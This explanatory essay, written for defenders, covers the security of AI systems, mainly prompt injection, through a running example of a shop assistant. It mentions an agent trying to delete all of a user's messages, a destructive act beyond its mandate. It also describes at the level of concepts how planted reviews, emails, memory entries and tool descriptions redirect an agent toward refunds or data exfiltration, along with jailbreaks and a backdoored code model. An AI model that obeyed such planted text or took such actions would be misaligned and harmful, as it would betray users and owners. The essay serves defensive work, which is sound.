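# The attack surface of AI systems: protecting people from a model's outputs and protecting the model from attackers

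## What an attack surface is, and what AI adds to it

The attack surface of a computer system is the set of points at which an attacker can send data into the system, take data out of it or make it act. Security engineers use the idea to decide which parts of a program most need protection. It also applies to products built on artificial intelligence, such as chatbots, email assistants and programs that carry out tasks for their users. These products have more such points than the software they replace, and older defences handle some of the points badly. An AI system can also harm people when nobody is attacking it, so people need protection from its outputs as well.

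A hypothetical online shop puts an AI assistant on its website. The assistant holds 100,000 conversations a month, answers questions about products, looks up orders and can issue refunds. Its attack surface includes the chat box, but also the product reviews it reads before answering and the refund system.

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines an *attack surface* as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can "try to enter" the system, affect it or get data out of it. Because the definition requires only that an attacker can try, a point belongs to the surface whether or not anyone has yet found a flaw behind it. An entry point is a place where outside data comes in, and an exit point is a place where the system sends data or acts on the world.

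### Counting opportunities instead of bugs

Two older ways of judging a program's security were to count the bugs in its code and to count how often it appeared in public security bulletins. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, criticizes both. A bug count misses undiscovered bugs, perhaps including the one an attacker will use, and gives a trivial bug the same weight as a disastrous one. A bulletin count ignores how a particular machine is set up. The paper instead counts "attack opportunities", which are features more likely than others to be used in an attack, such as open network connections, guest accounts and services that start by default.

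Their scheme has three dimensions: the programs and data an attacker wants to control or can use to gain that control, the channels that lead to them, and the access rights that restrict them. Channels are counted separately because an attacker may be able to reach the same flaw through several of them. In Windows, for example, the browser and the mail program both relied on a faulty component for displaying web pages, so an attacker could exploit the bug through a website or an email. Blocking the email route would have removed one opportunity for attack even if the bug remained.

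For Windows, the three researchers counted twenty kinds of opportunity for attack, each with a weight. An installed service counted 0.4, plus 0.8 if it ran by default and 0.9 if it ran with administrator rights, so a service that did both counted 2.1. By this measure, Windows Server 2003 in its default state had a much smaller attack surface than Windows NT 4.0 or Windows 2000. Two of the researchers worked for Microsoft, and their evidence that the scores tracked real security was anecdotal. The sum also ignored interactions, so an open connection counted the same whether the service behind it had an administrator's powers or an ordinary user's.

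*An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) makes the measure more systematic. It defines the surface by three kinds of resources an attacker can use. Methods are the functions in the program that receive or send data. Channels are the connections through which outsiders reach the program. Untrusted data items are stored data, such as files, that both the program and the attacker can access. An attacker who writes to a file that the program later reads has sent it data without connecting to it, and many of the security problems with AI systems are indirect in this way.

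Each resource then receives a weight:

contribution = damage potential ÷ attacker effort

Damage potential is the harm an attacker could do by using a resource. The researchers judge a method's damage potential by the privileges the method runs with. Effort is the work an attacker must do to acquire the access rights the resource requires. The researchers add up the contributions of methods, channels and data items separately, which gives three totals.

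Their worked example compares two programs that deliver email to people's mail apps, Courier and Cyrus. Courier's data items included 74 file entries that only an administrator could reach, 13 that needed a user's login and 53 open to anybody on the machine. Every file had a damage potential of 1, and the three levels of access had efforts of 5, 3 and 1, in that order. Dividing damage potential by effort and adding up the entries gives 74/5 + 13/3 + 53/1 = 72.13. The 53 open entries account for nearly three quarters of that total.

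| Dimension | Courier | Cyrus |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | 522.00 | 383.60 |
| Channels | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| Data items | 72.13 | 66.50 |

(The terms printed for Courier's methods actually add up to about 474, which doesn't change the ranking.) Neither program is better in every respect. Cyrus is the better choice for an operator worried about an intruder gaining higher privileges on the machine, and Courier for one worried about open connections.

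The weights are a matter of judgement, and that judgement can change which system scores higher. Manadhata and colleagues varied the spacing between privilege levels and between access levels for two file-transfer programs. Under one choice, ProFTPD scored 349.7 and Wu-FTPD scored 444.6; under another, ProFTPD scored 1,785.3 and Wu-FTPD scored 1,672.1. The scores are therefore useful for comparing similar systems, or two versions of one system, but a small difference means little. A large attack surface indicates that any flaws in the code will be easier to reach and will do more damage when somebody reaches them, but it doesn't show that the code is poor.

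The ratio does capture the value of restricting access. Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing, in *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Enterprise Software*, give the example of a function with a damage potential of 73. If anyone may call it, the effort is 1 and the function contributes 73. If only the system's own components may call it, the effort is 18 and the contribution drops to about 4, even though the function's code is the same. They also scored three successive versions of a service made by the software company SAP at 4,649, 4,687 and 5,298. Before the third version, SAP's developers had closed one public interface to outsiders, but the new features added more to the score than closing the interface removed.

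### How a model becomes part of a product

An AI assistant is a very large new feature, and describing its parts makes it easier to see the points it adds to the attack surface. This paragraph and the next two largely follow Rescorla's *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026). A language model is a structure filled with numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the training data. In the first and longest stage, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. For example, the most likely continuation of "four score and seven" is "years". A second stage, fine-tuning, uses a much smaller set of example conversations and rated answers to make the model a usable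 assistant that declines certain requests.

The text that goes into the model is called the prompt. The organisation that builds the product usually writes the first part, the system prompt. The shop's system prompt might restrict the assistant to questions about goods and orders. The customer's message follows. The model's training ended before yesterday's price change, so the shop may add retrieval, in which a program searches the shop's documents for relevant passages and pastes them into the prompt.

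A model becomes an agent when its output can trigger actions through tools, which are functions that other software runs for it. For example, when a customer asks where a parcel is, the model might call a tool that looks up the delivery status.

1. A program around the model, the wrapper, sends it the system prompt, the customer's message and a list of the available tools with a description of each.
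2. The model processes all this and, where the answer depends on a tool, produces a specially structured piece of text that names the order lookup and gives the order number.
3. The wrapper recognises the structure and runs the lookup. The customer sees none of this.
4. The wrapper adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole back to the model.
5. The model produces either another tool request or an ordinary reply, which the wrapper passes to the customer.

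The model does not access the order database directly. It produces text and ordinary software acts on it, so that software can also refuse to act between the second point and the third. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a review of the attack surface of agents, therefore treats the model as an untrusted generator of code whose output needs checking before anything executes it. The fourth step deserves equal suspicion, because whatever the tool returns becomes part of the next prompt, including a delivery note typed by a stranger, which makes the tool an entry point as well as an exit point.

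The damage an attacker can do through this loop falls into three traditional categories in computer security. Confidentiality means only the right people can see information, and it fails if the assistant shows one customer another's address. Integrity means data and actions match what their owner intends, and it fails if the assistant refunds an order that nobody returned. Availability means the system works when people need it, and it fails if an attacker keeps the assistant calling tools until it stops answering or uses up the shop's budget.

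Adding a tool takes little more than connecting it and describing it to the model, so it is easy to add too many. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) applies the weighted measure to tools. It adds up the risk of every tool visible to the model at a given moment, counting 0 for a tool that only reads, 1 for a reversible change and 4 for an action that is irreversible, is visible to outsiders or moves money. A shop's AI assistant with an order lookup, a tool for changing delivery times, a refund tool and an email tool would score 0 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. Answering a customer's question about shoe sizes requires a score of 0, so all 9 points are unnecessary exposure. The paper's own example is an email agent asked to summarise a message. The agent doesn't need tools that send, forward or delete mail, and if they are visible while the model processes an attacker's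 email, the only remaining protection is the model's own refusal to use them.

The measure gives a score of 0 to a tool that reads customer records, although that tool is the most likely to matter for confidentiality. It also drops the attacker's effort from the ratio and scores tools one at a time, even though Iyer and Babu acknowledge that tools that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. The measure is still useful for checking how much power a model has that it doesn't need.

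Other definitions written for agents focus more on how an attacker gets in. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents, defines an attack surface as an interface through which an adversary can influence the agent's behaviour, and looks for such interfaces around the agent's instructions, user input, memory and tools. Unlike the NIST definition, this one leaves out attackers who only want to take data. Researchers have also turned to the entry points that agents add. Among 74 papers with an identifiable route of attack, *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) counts 24 that go through the responses of tools and 17 through retrieved documents, neither of which a plain chatbot has. The survey found no papers on one of its eight entry points, but that is not evidence that the entry point is safe.

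### Instructions and data in one stream

The telephone network once had a similar weakness. It carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tones could send it commands. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the problem lasted until engineers moved the control signals to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s. The essay traces many later security flaws to the same mixing of data with commands, including SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

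Databases have a cure for that. With a parameterised query, the programmer fixes the command in advance and passes the user's text separately, so the database engine cannot interpret the text as a command, whatever it contains. Language models have no equivalent. The shop's rules, the customer's question and a stranger's review arrive as a single sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins and ends, but nothing guarantees that the model will keep the parts separate. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that inside the model there is no data and no instruction, "only ever 'next token'". This makes it possible to plant instructions in content that a model will read, an attack called prompt injection.

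Whether the weakness is permanent is disputed. David C thinks it may never be eliminated the way SQL injection can be. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) try to remove it by changing how the model represents its input. A conventional model converts a token into the same list of numbers whether it appears in the operator's instructions or in someone else's document, so the model has to infer the difference from context. ASIDE applies a fixed rotation to the numbers for data tokens, which makes instructions and data distinct from the model's first layer onward.

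The researchers took 9,160 pairs of instructions and data and inserted an unrelated command into one part or the other. A model scores well if it carries out the command when it appears in the instructions and ignores it when it appears in the data. ASIDE raised the separation score by between 12 and 44 percentage points over the same models with ordinary markers. On one set of planted instructions, the average rate of successful attack fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent, and on a harder set from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent. These were small models with no special training against attacks, so we can infer little from these rates about the best current products. Unlike a parameterised query, which rules the attack out, the rotation only makes it rarer, so an attacker who fails can try again.

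Even perfect separation would solve only part of the problem. ASIDE requires the data to be identified beforehand. This is easy in an email client, where the contents of a message should never count as instructions. In the shop, the customer's message is untrusted, but the assistant's job is to carry out customers' requests, and no rule about roles can determine which ones it should grant.

The single stream also lets attackers use plain language. Attacking a database takes some knowledge of its query language, but in David C's example, a job applicant needs only to hide a sentence in a CV to get a favourable verdict from a recruiter's AI system. Many more people can write a sentence than can write an exploit. The ratio of damage to effort does not reflect this change, because it counts access rights but not skill. Defenders also cannot list every sentence they want to block. A filter may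 block a known phrase, but the same request can be paraphrased endlessly, and a language model is good at recognising the shared meaning.

### Behaviour that nobody can fully predict

Programmers write ordinary software as rules, and despite their mistakes, it mostly does what the rules dictate. An AI model's behavior comes from training instead, and as Rescorla explains, nobody can reliably predict how a model will behave on a new input, even one that closely resembles its training examples. Many systems also give different answers to the same input, because they pick each token partly by chance from the likely ones. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of how an AI system will behave later than it would be for a tax calculator.

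Suppose, for illustration, that the shop's assistant goes badly wrong in one out of every 10,000 conversations with well-meaning customers. A trial of 1,000 conversations would have about a 90 per cent chance of showing no failures, yet the live assistant would fail about ten times a month if it handled 100,000 conversations. An attacker, however, searches for inputs that make the assistant fail and repeats them. A trick that works on average once in a hundred attempts has a 63 per cent chance of working at least once in a hundred independent attempts.

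This changes how to estimate damage potential. An engineer can read an ordinary function's code and see what it can do with its privileges. For a model, Dehghantanha makes the cautious assumption that it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. David C concludes that, in practice, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. On the shop's old website, the review form only led to a page of reviews. Once an assistant that can issue refunds reads those reviews, the form's damage potential includes the refunds.

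## Deciding who is protected from whom

An attacker can plant a review that gets a shop's AI assistant to pay out a refund, which loses the shop money. The assistant can also put a customer in hospital without any attack, by wrongly saying that two cleaning products are safe to mix. Most people who work on AI would call the first a security problem and the second a safety problem. But they disagree about what distinguishes the two, and the answer determines how to classify harder cases.

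### Starting from what needs protection, or from intent

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes safety from security by what each protects. Safety work prevents harm that a system might do to the world around it, including its users, while security work protects the system itself from malicious outsiders. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is a safety failure, whereas a company letting an attacker alter its training data is a security failure, even if the altered data never hurts anyone. Safety researchers have mostly studied accidents and security researchers have mostly studied attackers, but Qi and colleagues treat this as a habit of the two fields, not as the definition.

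*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent. It defines safety as avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes" to people, environments or institutions, and security as resilience against intentional attacks on the system's data, algorithms or operations.

In their main example, Alice sends Bob a message over a line where noise may change part of it. She also sends a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob repeats the computation on what he receives, and if the two numbers differ, he knows the message has changed. A simple checksum adds up the digits. If Alice sends 25 with the checksum 7 and noise turns the 25 into 26, Bob gets 8 and asks her to send it again.

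Now suppose an attacker, Eve, controls the line. She changes 25 to 95, works out that the digits add up to 14, and replaces the checksum, so Bob's check passes. To guard against this, Alice needs a message authentication code, which she computes from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob have. Eve can still change the message, but she can't produce a matching code without the key.

Alice and Bob want the same thing in both cases, and a forged message can do the same damage as a garbled one. But a checksum that catches accidental errors is useless against Eve, who forges messages deliberately. Intent is therefore worth asking about, because it affects which tools will work. The analogy makes AI security look easier than it is, since prompt injection has no defense as dependable as a secret key.

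### Where the definitions disagree

Suppose a user words a request so that a chatbot gives dangerous advice that its developers trained it to refuse, then uses the advice to injure someone. Lin and colleagues class such a jailbreak as a security matter because the user acted on purpose. Qi and colleagues would count the broken guardrail (the training and filters that make the chatbot refuse) as a security failure, because the guardrail is part of the system, and the injury as a safety failure, because the victim is outside it.

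This division helps with an old argument about whether jailbreaks matter. Critics pointed out that a jailbroken model's instructions for building a bomb were naive and impractical, so breaking the guardrail did little harm. Qi and colleagues answered that researchers should study how attackers can break guardrails even while the harm is small, because more powerful models would do more harm. Later events supported them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

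In another case, an attacker uses prompt injection to make an assistant harm its own user. The user asks for a summary of a stranger's email, and the assistant forwards the user's other messages to the stranger. Lin and colleagues classify this as a security problem too. Qi and colleagues describe it as a security failure that leads to a safety failure, and because this sequence is common, they call security a precondition for safety.

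Classifying by intent labels both cases "security", although the user is the attacker in the jailbreak and the victim in the email attack. A team can't tell from that label whom to protect. The system has to treat the user's words with suspicion to stop the jailbreak, but give them more authority than the stranger's to stop the email attack.

The word "unintended" also leaves open whose intention counts. Lin and colleagues call the crash of a hijacked car a safety failure caused by a security breach, but the hijacker may well have intended the crash. If harm counts as unintended whenever the manufacturer didn't intend it, then the harm from every outside attack is unintended, and intent no longer separates safety from security.

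Intent is hard to observe. Chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests, and Rescorla notes that this gives ordinary users a reason to try again with more pressure, for example by writing that they will be fired if the chatbot doesn't help. An attacker might write the same sentence. Qi and colleagues also mention people who provoke a chatbot out of curiosity or for amusement, citing the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

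An owner who builds an assistant to cheat its users fits neither of Lin and colleagues' definitions. The harm is intentional, so it isn't a safety failure, and the system works as its owner designed it, so nobody has attacked it. Qi and colleagues' definition would make it a safety failure, but safety work usually relies on the owner to fix the failure. Rescorla includes malicious providers under security, which makes sense if security means protecting users as well as the system.

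### One word or two

The *International AI Safety Report*, prepared with help from over 100 experts worldwide, uses "safety" more broadly than either paper. In the glossary of the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". They define security as resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of the model's source code. A jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon would therefore be a safety problem, and the theft of the model would be a security problem. Lin and colleagues had already criticised the 2025 edition for including malicious use under safety.

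There is a case for using one broad term for safety and security. Some controls work against both accidents and attacks, and an injured person gains nothing from knowing which category the harm falls under. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of ways to validate agents, combines the two under "safety" because both concern the limits on what an agent may do. It still counts them separately, though, and of its 61 safety papers, 23 deal with safe functioning, 29 with attacks and only 9 with both. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025), Chris Sestito, who heads the AI security company HiddenLayer, warns that overly rigid definitions could backfire because real problems don't divide neatly into bias and content.

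The main argument against a single term is that security can be left out by accident. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who call for "AI safety" rules and assume that these include security, while the policymakers who write the rules assume that they don't. Something similar happened with medical devices in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration already required manufacturers to manage safety risks, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress passed a law on it in 2022. Qi and colleagues also searched Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never about the security of AI. Word counts are weak evidence of what a company tested. The medical device case is more convincing because a regulator found a gap and had to fill it.

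Translation adds to the confusion because Chinese and Russian each have one word for both safety and security, *anquan* and *bezopasnost*. In nuclear diplomacy, the United States could share safety techniques more readily than security techniques, because sharing security techniques could expose its own weaknesses. Negotiators therefore had to spell out which they meant, and Qi and colleagues expect the same difficulty in talks about AI.

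Organisations that distinguish the terms often do so for practical reasons. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for auditors, separates attacks from unintentional failures because threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adopts Lin and colleagues' definitions but arranges its chapters by shared defences, pairing safety with robustness and security with privacy. It therefore discusses prompt injection, which is plainly an attack, in the safety chapter.

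Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, objects to the broad term for a different reason. The international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what counts as tolerable depends on society's current values. Computer security, by contrast, usually means enforcing a policy that the system's owner wrote. AI companies publish "frontier safety frameworks", in which they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promise safeguards once a model crosses them. Singhal argues that these are security documents, because the company writes the policy and then checks its own model against it. The shop's assistant could likewise follow every rule in its system prompt and still give bad advice about cleaning products if the shop never wrote a rule about them.

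Under Qi and colleagues' definition, the thresholds for biological weapons still count as safety because they are meant to protect the public. Singhal accepts that such restrictions can reduce real risk. The objection is strongest on who decides how much risk is acceptable, and renaming the frameworks would not resolve that.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been security from the start.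 Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that other government programmes were dealing with bias and that the country could not ignore risks from the models themselves.

Experts who spoke to Axios worried that a narrow view of safety might leave out ethical concerns such as bias, and the government had said that this institute would leave them out. "Security" in the new name mostly means the security of the country and its citizens. A model that helps someone make a chemical weapon is a safety problem under Qi and colleagues' definition, because the harm is to the outside world, but a security problem under Lin and colleagues' definition, because somebody intends the harm. Accidents caused by the models themselves are a safety problem under both. The new name therefore doesn't match either definition, and the AI Security Institute's website still gives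 its goal as AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial".

### Average loss and worst loss

The difference between accidents and attacks also has a mathematical form. Let x stand for an input, such as a customer's message, p(x) for how often ordinary customers send it, and L(x) for the loss if they do. The average loss adds up all the inputs, each weighted by how common it is:

average loss = p(x₁) × L(x₁) + p(x₂) × L(x₂) + …

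Safety work often tries to make this sum as small as possible. For example, a model provider collects requests that the model should refuse and trains the model until it rarely answers them. An attacker doesn't pick inputs at the rate that ordinary customers do, so p(x) no longer matters:

worst loss = the largest L(x) among the inputs an attacker can send

Security work tries to minimise the worst outcome an attacker can cause, which mathematicians call a min-max problem. Qi and colleagues point out that a failure that happens by accident once in a million times might happen every time if an attacker controls its trigger.

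Suppose the shop's assistant has two flaws. It misunderstands a customer in one conversation out of 1,000 and refunds $20 too much, which costs $2,000 a month at 100,000 conversations a month. A strange phrase also makes it refund $500. Ordinary customers use the phrase in one conversation out of a million, or about once every ten months, so it costs only $50 a month on average. The shop considers training the assistant more on ordinary conversations, which would prevent nine tenths of the misunderstandings but would not change how it responds to the phrase. It also considers having the refund software enforce a $50 limit per conversation, which would not affect the misunderstandings.

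| Control | Average loss per month from ordinary customers | Worst loss in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,050 | $500 |
| More training | $250 | $500 |
| Refund limit | $2,005 | $50 |

The training is an excellent safety control but does nothing for security. If an attacker discovers the phrase and uses it in 1,000 conversations, the shop loses $500,000 with the training and $50,000 with the limit. Someone who looked only at the monthly average would choose the training and might think the problem was nearly solved.

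The opposite mistake is to discard a control because an attacker can beat it. Some AI companies put a watermark, a hidden signal, in the text or images their models produce so that people can tell where it came from. An attacker can remove a text watermark by rewording the document, since there is always another version with the same meaning and no watermark. People can still use the watermark to identify output from anyone who isn't trying to hide its origin. Qi and colleagues cite similar evidence from image recognition, where a defence that attackers had already bypassed still made a model considerably better at handling ordinary distortions.

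The two goals can also conflict. In adversarial training, developers search for the most damaging small changes to each training example, then train the model to handle them. This improves the worst case but can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, which may make the system less safe for people who never encounter an attacker. Considering only the worst case would also lead to absurd results, since the shop could reduce the worst refund to zero by never giving refunds. The maximum also doesn't reflect how hard the worst input is to find, so it stays the same when a control makes an attack harder but not impossible.

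Tests can measure the two kinds of performance separately. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) first gives a system plainly worded hazardous requests, then the same requests rewritten with an attack technique, and compares the results. The comparison shows how much protection the known attacks remove. It can't establish the most protection an attacker could remove, because an attacker may invent a new technique or keep trying.

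### Who is malicious and who gets hurt

Someone who runs an AI system will find it more useful to ask who is malicious and who gets hurt than to settle what the two words mean. Rescorla sorts cases by who is malicious: nobody, the user, the model provider or a third party who supplies data. The table below also sorts them by who is harmed. "Owner" means the organisation responsible for the system, which is the shop for the shop's assistant and the model provider for the model itself.

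Each cell also lists who must act, normally whoever controls the part that failed. If that party is malicious, the duty passes to whoever chose to rely on it, or to a regulator. The self-driving car and the Amazon attack come from Qi and colleagues, the poisoned medical data comes from Lin and colleagues, and the shop example is invented. The other cases come from Rescorla, who describes those involving a malicious provider as risks, not known events.

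| Malicious party | Harm to the user | Harm to other people | Harm to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | An agent tries to delete all of a Meta employee's messages. Must act: the agent's developer | A self-driving car hits a pedestrian. Must act: the car's manufacturer | The shop's assistant refunds too much by mistake. Must act: the shop |
| The user | (empty) | Users have the Grok image tool turn ordinary photos of people into explicit ones. Must act: the model provider | A rival company trains its own model on a model's answers without permission. Must act: the model provider |
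| A third party | Planted instructions make Amazon's assistant for businesses produce a link that, when clicked, sends the chat history to an attacker. Must act: Amazon | An attacker poisons the training data of a medical system, which then gives patients wrong diagnoses. Must act: the system's developer | A planted review triggers refunds. Must act: the shop |
| The provider | A chatbot's provider sells what users told it about their health. Must act: a regulator | A provider misuses recordings of patients that a doctor's transcription service sends it. Must act: the service and the medical practice | A model writes insecure code only when it works for a particular company. Must act: that company |

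The rows need different controls, from better training and testing in the first to careful choice of suppliers in the last. One cell is empty because people who want to hurt themselves are not attackers. Someone in a crisis may reword a question to get past a refusal, which looks like a jailbreak, but that person needs protection and belongs in the first row. The transcription case shows why "other people" need their own column. The patient never chose the transcription service, may not know which model it uses, and can't change the settings of either.

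An incident can also involve more than one failure. The users who made explicit images with Grok were malicious, but they hardly needed to attack the tool because it did not effectively restrict such images. This can affect liability. Qi and colleagues suggest that under US law, with some caveats, a company that installed no guardrails could be liable for the harm its model causes. If the company followed best practice and users got past the guardrails anyway, a court might find that the users' actions broke the causal link between the company and the harm. The company could also argue that the industry has no settled best practice for stopping such attacks.

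## Mapping the points an attacker can reach

Knowing who might be malicious and who might get hurt doesn't tell a team where an attack could enter its own system or how far it could get. For that, the team needs a map of the system, which it can make in five steps:

1. Draw the data flows. Put the model, the program around it, every tool and every store of data on one page, and draw an arrow wherever data moves from one to another. Include the people who type something in or read what comes out.
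2. List the entry points, the exit points and the assets, which are whatever an attacker would want to steal, change or use up.
3. Next to each entry point, write down who can put data there. The entry is untrusted if the answer includes anybody the organisation has no particular reason to trust.
4. Trace every path from an untrusted entry to an exit, and note which assets the model can reach along the way.
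5. Rank the paths by the damage an attacker could do, divided by the effort it would take.

The third step needs care because trust in a source depends on who can write to it, not on where the organisation keeps it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, lists six kinds of actor to check: the developer, the operator, the user, other agents, suppliers, and the "environment", which includes anyone whose text the agent reads. Any of them may turn hostile while the others stay honest. Chu argues that the environment deserves the least trust, yet most agents treat whatever their tools return as fact.

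### The shop assistant in three stages

Suppose the shop launches its assistant with chat only. The assistant answers from its system prompt, so the chat box is its only untrusted entry point and the reply is its only exit. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes simple chatbots as having only one attack route, from the user's input to the model's output. An attacker might copy out the system prompt or run up the shop's computing bill, but nobody else sees the reply.

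The shop then lets the assistant read product reviews and incoming customer service emails. Three untrusted entries now lead to one exit, making three paths. The assistant can still only reply, but strangers can now influence what it tells other people. The inbox is also an asset, because it holds other customers' messages.

Finally, the shop lets the assistant issue refunds and send email. The assistant can't refund an order without looking it up, so customers' order records, with their names, addresses and purchases, come within its reach. There are now three exits, and each of the three entries can lead to any of them:

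untrusted entries × exits = 3 × 3 = 9 paths

Multiplying makes sense because everything the model reads ends up in one prompt. Kim and colleagues point out that data in an agent can flow from any untrusted input to any output, whereas programming languages and access controls regulate the flow in ordinary software. Adding one more exit would add three paths, and then adding another source of outside text would add four. The product is an upper limit because the program around the model can block some paths. If it withheld the refund tool whenever the prompt contained a review, eight of the nine paths would remain.

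Some of the nine paths are much worse than others. The table gives a bad but plausible outcome for each, with damage scored from 1 to 10. Effort is scored 1 if anybody can write to the entry and 2 if an attacker must buy something first. The scores are invented, and a real team would set its own.

| Entry | Exit: reply | Exit: refund | Exit: outgoing email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat box (effort 1) | A visitor reads another customer's order: 6 ÷ 1 = 6 | A visitor gets a refund for goods never returned: 5 ÷ 1 = 5 | The shop's address sends a visitor's scam to strangers: 4 ÷ 1 = 4 |
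| Incoming email (effort 1) | A customer receives false advice from a stranger's email: 3 ÷ 1 = 3 | The sender gets a refund for goods never returned: 5 ÷ 1 = 5 | Order records go to the sender: 9 ÷ 1 = 9 |
| Reviews (effort 2) | Customers who ask about a product see a link to a fake shop: 6 ÷ 2 = 3 | Refunds go out when customers ask about a product: 6 ÷ 2 = 3 | Order records go to the reviewer: 9 ÷ 2 = 4.5 |

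The worst path starts and ends in email. The attacker writes the input and receives the output, and no customer needs to be chatting at the time. Kim and colleagues describe a similar attack, EchoLeak, in which a document in a business email led an agent to send its user's private data to an attacker's server without the user doing anything.

The ranking depends on the effort estimates. If the shop let anybody write reviews, the scores in the bottom row would double, and the path from reviews to outgoing email would tie for first place. The table also shows where one change would affect several paths. If the mail software sent email only to the address on the order under discussion, the damage would decrease in every row of the last column.

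### What the count leaves out

The count treats each conversation as separate, but some agents keep a memory between sessions. In a hypothetical example from Chu, a hostile document adds a false refund rule to a help-desk agent's long-term memory. The agent answers that day's request normally. Six weeks later, it retrieves the rule while handling another request and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund, yet the log of each session looks routine.

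On the shop's map, a memory would be an exit when the assistant writes to it and an entry when the assistant reads from it, so there would be four entries and four exits, giving 16 paths. The help-desk attack joins two of these, one from the document to the memory and one from the memory to the refund, so a team that examines paths one at a time could miss it. Chu therefore also sorts attacks by the delay between planting and harm. The harm may come in the same response, later in the session, in a later session, or with no time limit, as when a hidden behaviour in the model's weights stays inactive until triggered.

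Other agents are also entry points. Chu's help-desk agent can pass a case to a billing agent. If the billing agent trusts messages because of the sender's role, a hostile instruction in that case carries the help-desk agent's authority. Each agent needs its own map that includes the other agent's messages as an entry point. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) surveyed attacks on robots and other systems in which a model controls a body. They argue that before a robot accepts even a plausible claim from another robot, it must establish who made the claim and whether that robot had the authority to make it.

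The count starts too late to include some attacks, such as a supplier tampering with a model before the shop runs it. Kim and colleagues also describe attackers who put instructions in a tool's name or description. The model reads the descriptions of all its available tools, so a tool the shop connects through a common standard can be an entry point even if the assistant never calls it.

Other attacks need no exit, such as keeping the assistant busy until it uses up the shop's computing budget. Kim and colleagues note that both outsiders and ordinary users can do this, so the shop should also draw a line on its map from each entry to that budget.

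### Starting from a published map

A team can trace only the attacks it thinks of, so it should compare its map with published ones. The taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, NIST, March 2025) is a good source of common vocabulary. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

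The taxonomy's index for generative AI groups most attacks by goal: making the system unavailable, corrupting what it does, extracting private information, or misusing it. Indirect prompt injection, which reaches the model through content it reads, appears under the first three goals. In the shop's case, one planted review could stop the assistant from working, change its answers or expose an order, so a single path may need several entries in the damage column. The taxonomy has less than a page on the security of agents and excludes flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy.

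ATLAS, from the US research organisation MITRE, is larger and changes faster. It is a public collection of methods for attacking AI systems, arranged by tactic and technique. A tactic is the attacker's goal at some stage, such as getting initial access or taking data out, and a technique is a way to achieve it. The May 2026 data file (MITRE, 2026) has 16 tactics and 101 techniques, up from 15 and 66 in September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025).

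*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now releases a new version of ATLAS every month and lets users filter techniques by maturity. The lowest level, "feasible", means that a technique has worked in research. The levels above it are "demonstrated" and "realized", and "realized" means that the technique has been seen in real attacks. A team can use the filter to look first at what attackers have already used. However, maturity doesn't measure damage, so a "feasible" technique that exposes every order record may still deserve attention before a "realized" one that wastes a little computing time.

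In February 2026, MITRE also applied ATLAS to a single product, an agent called OpenClaw, and reported seven new techniques specific to it. Web search results, messages and add-on skills written by third parties could carry instructions that the agent would execute. One countermeasure MITRE recommended was restricting which tools the agent can use when it is working on untrusted data.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes much shorter lists. OWASP (2026) released the current Top 10 for applications built on language models in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the ten risks in order:

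1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom to act than it needs
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption of computing resources
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure, such as leaks of the system prompt
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses, which are flaws in how a system stores and searches text by meaning
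10. Improper output handling

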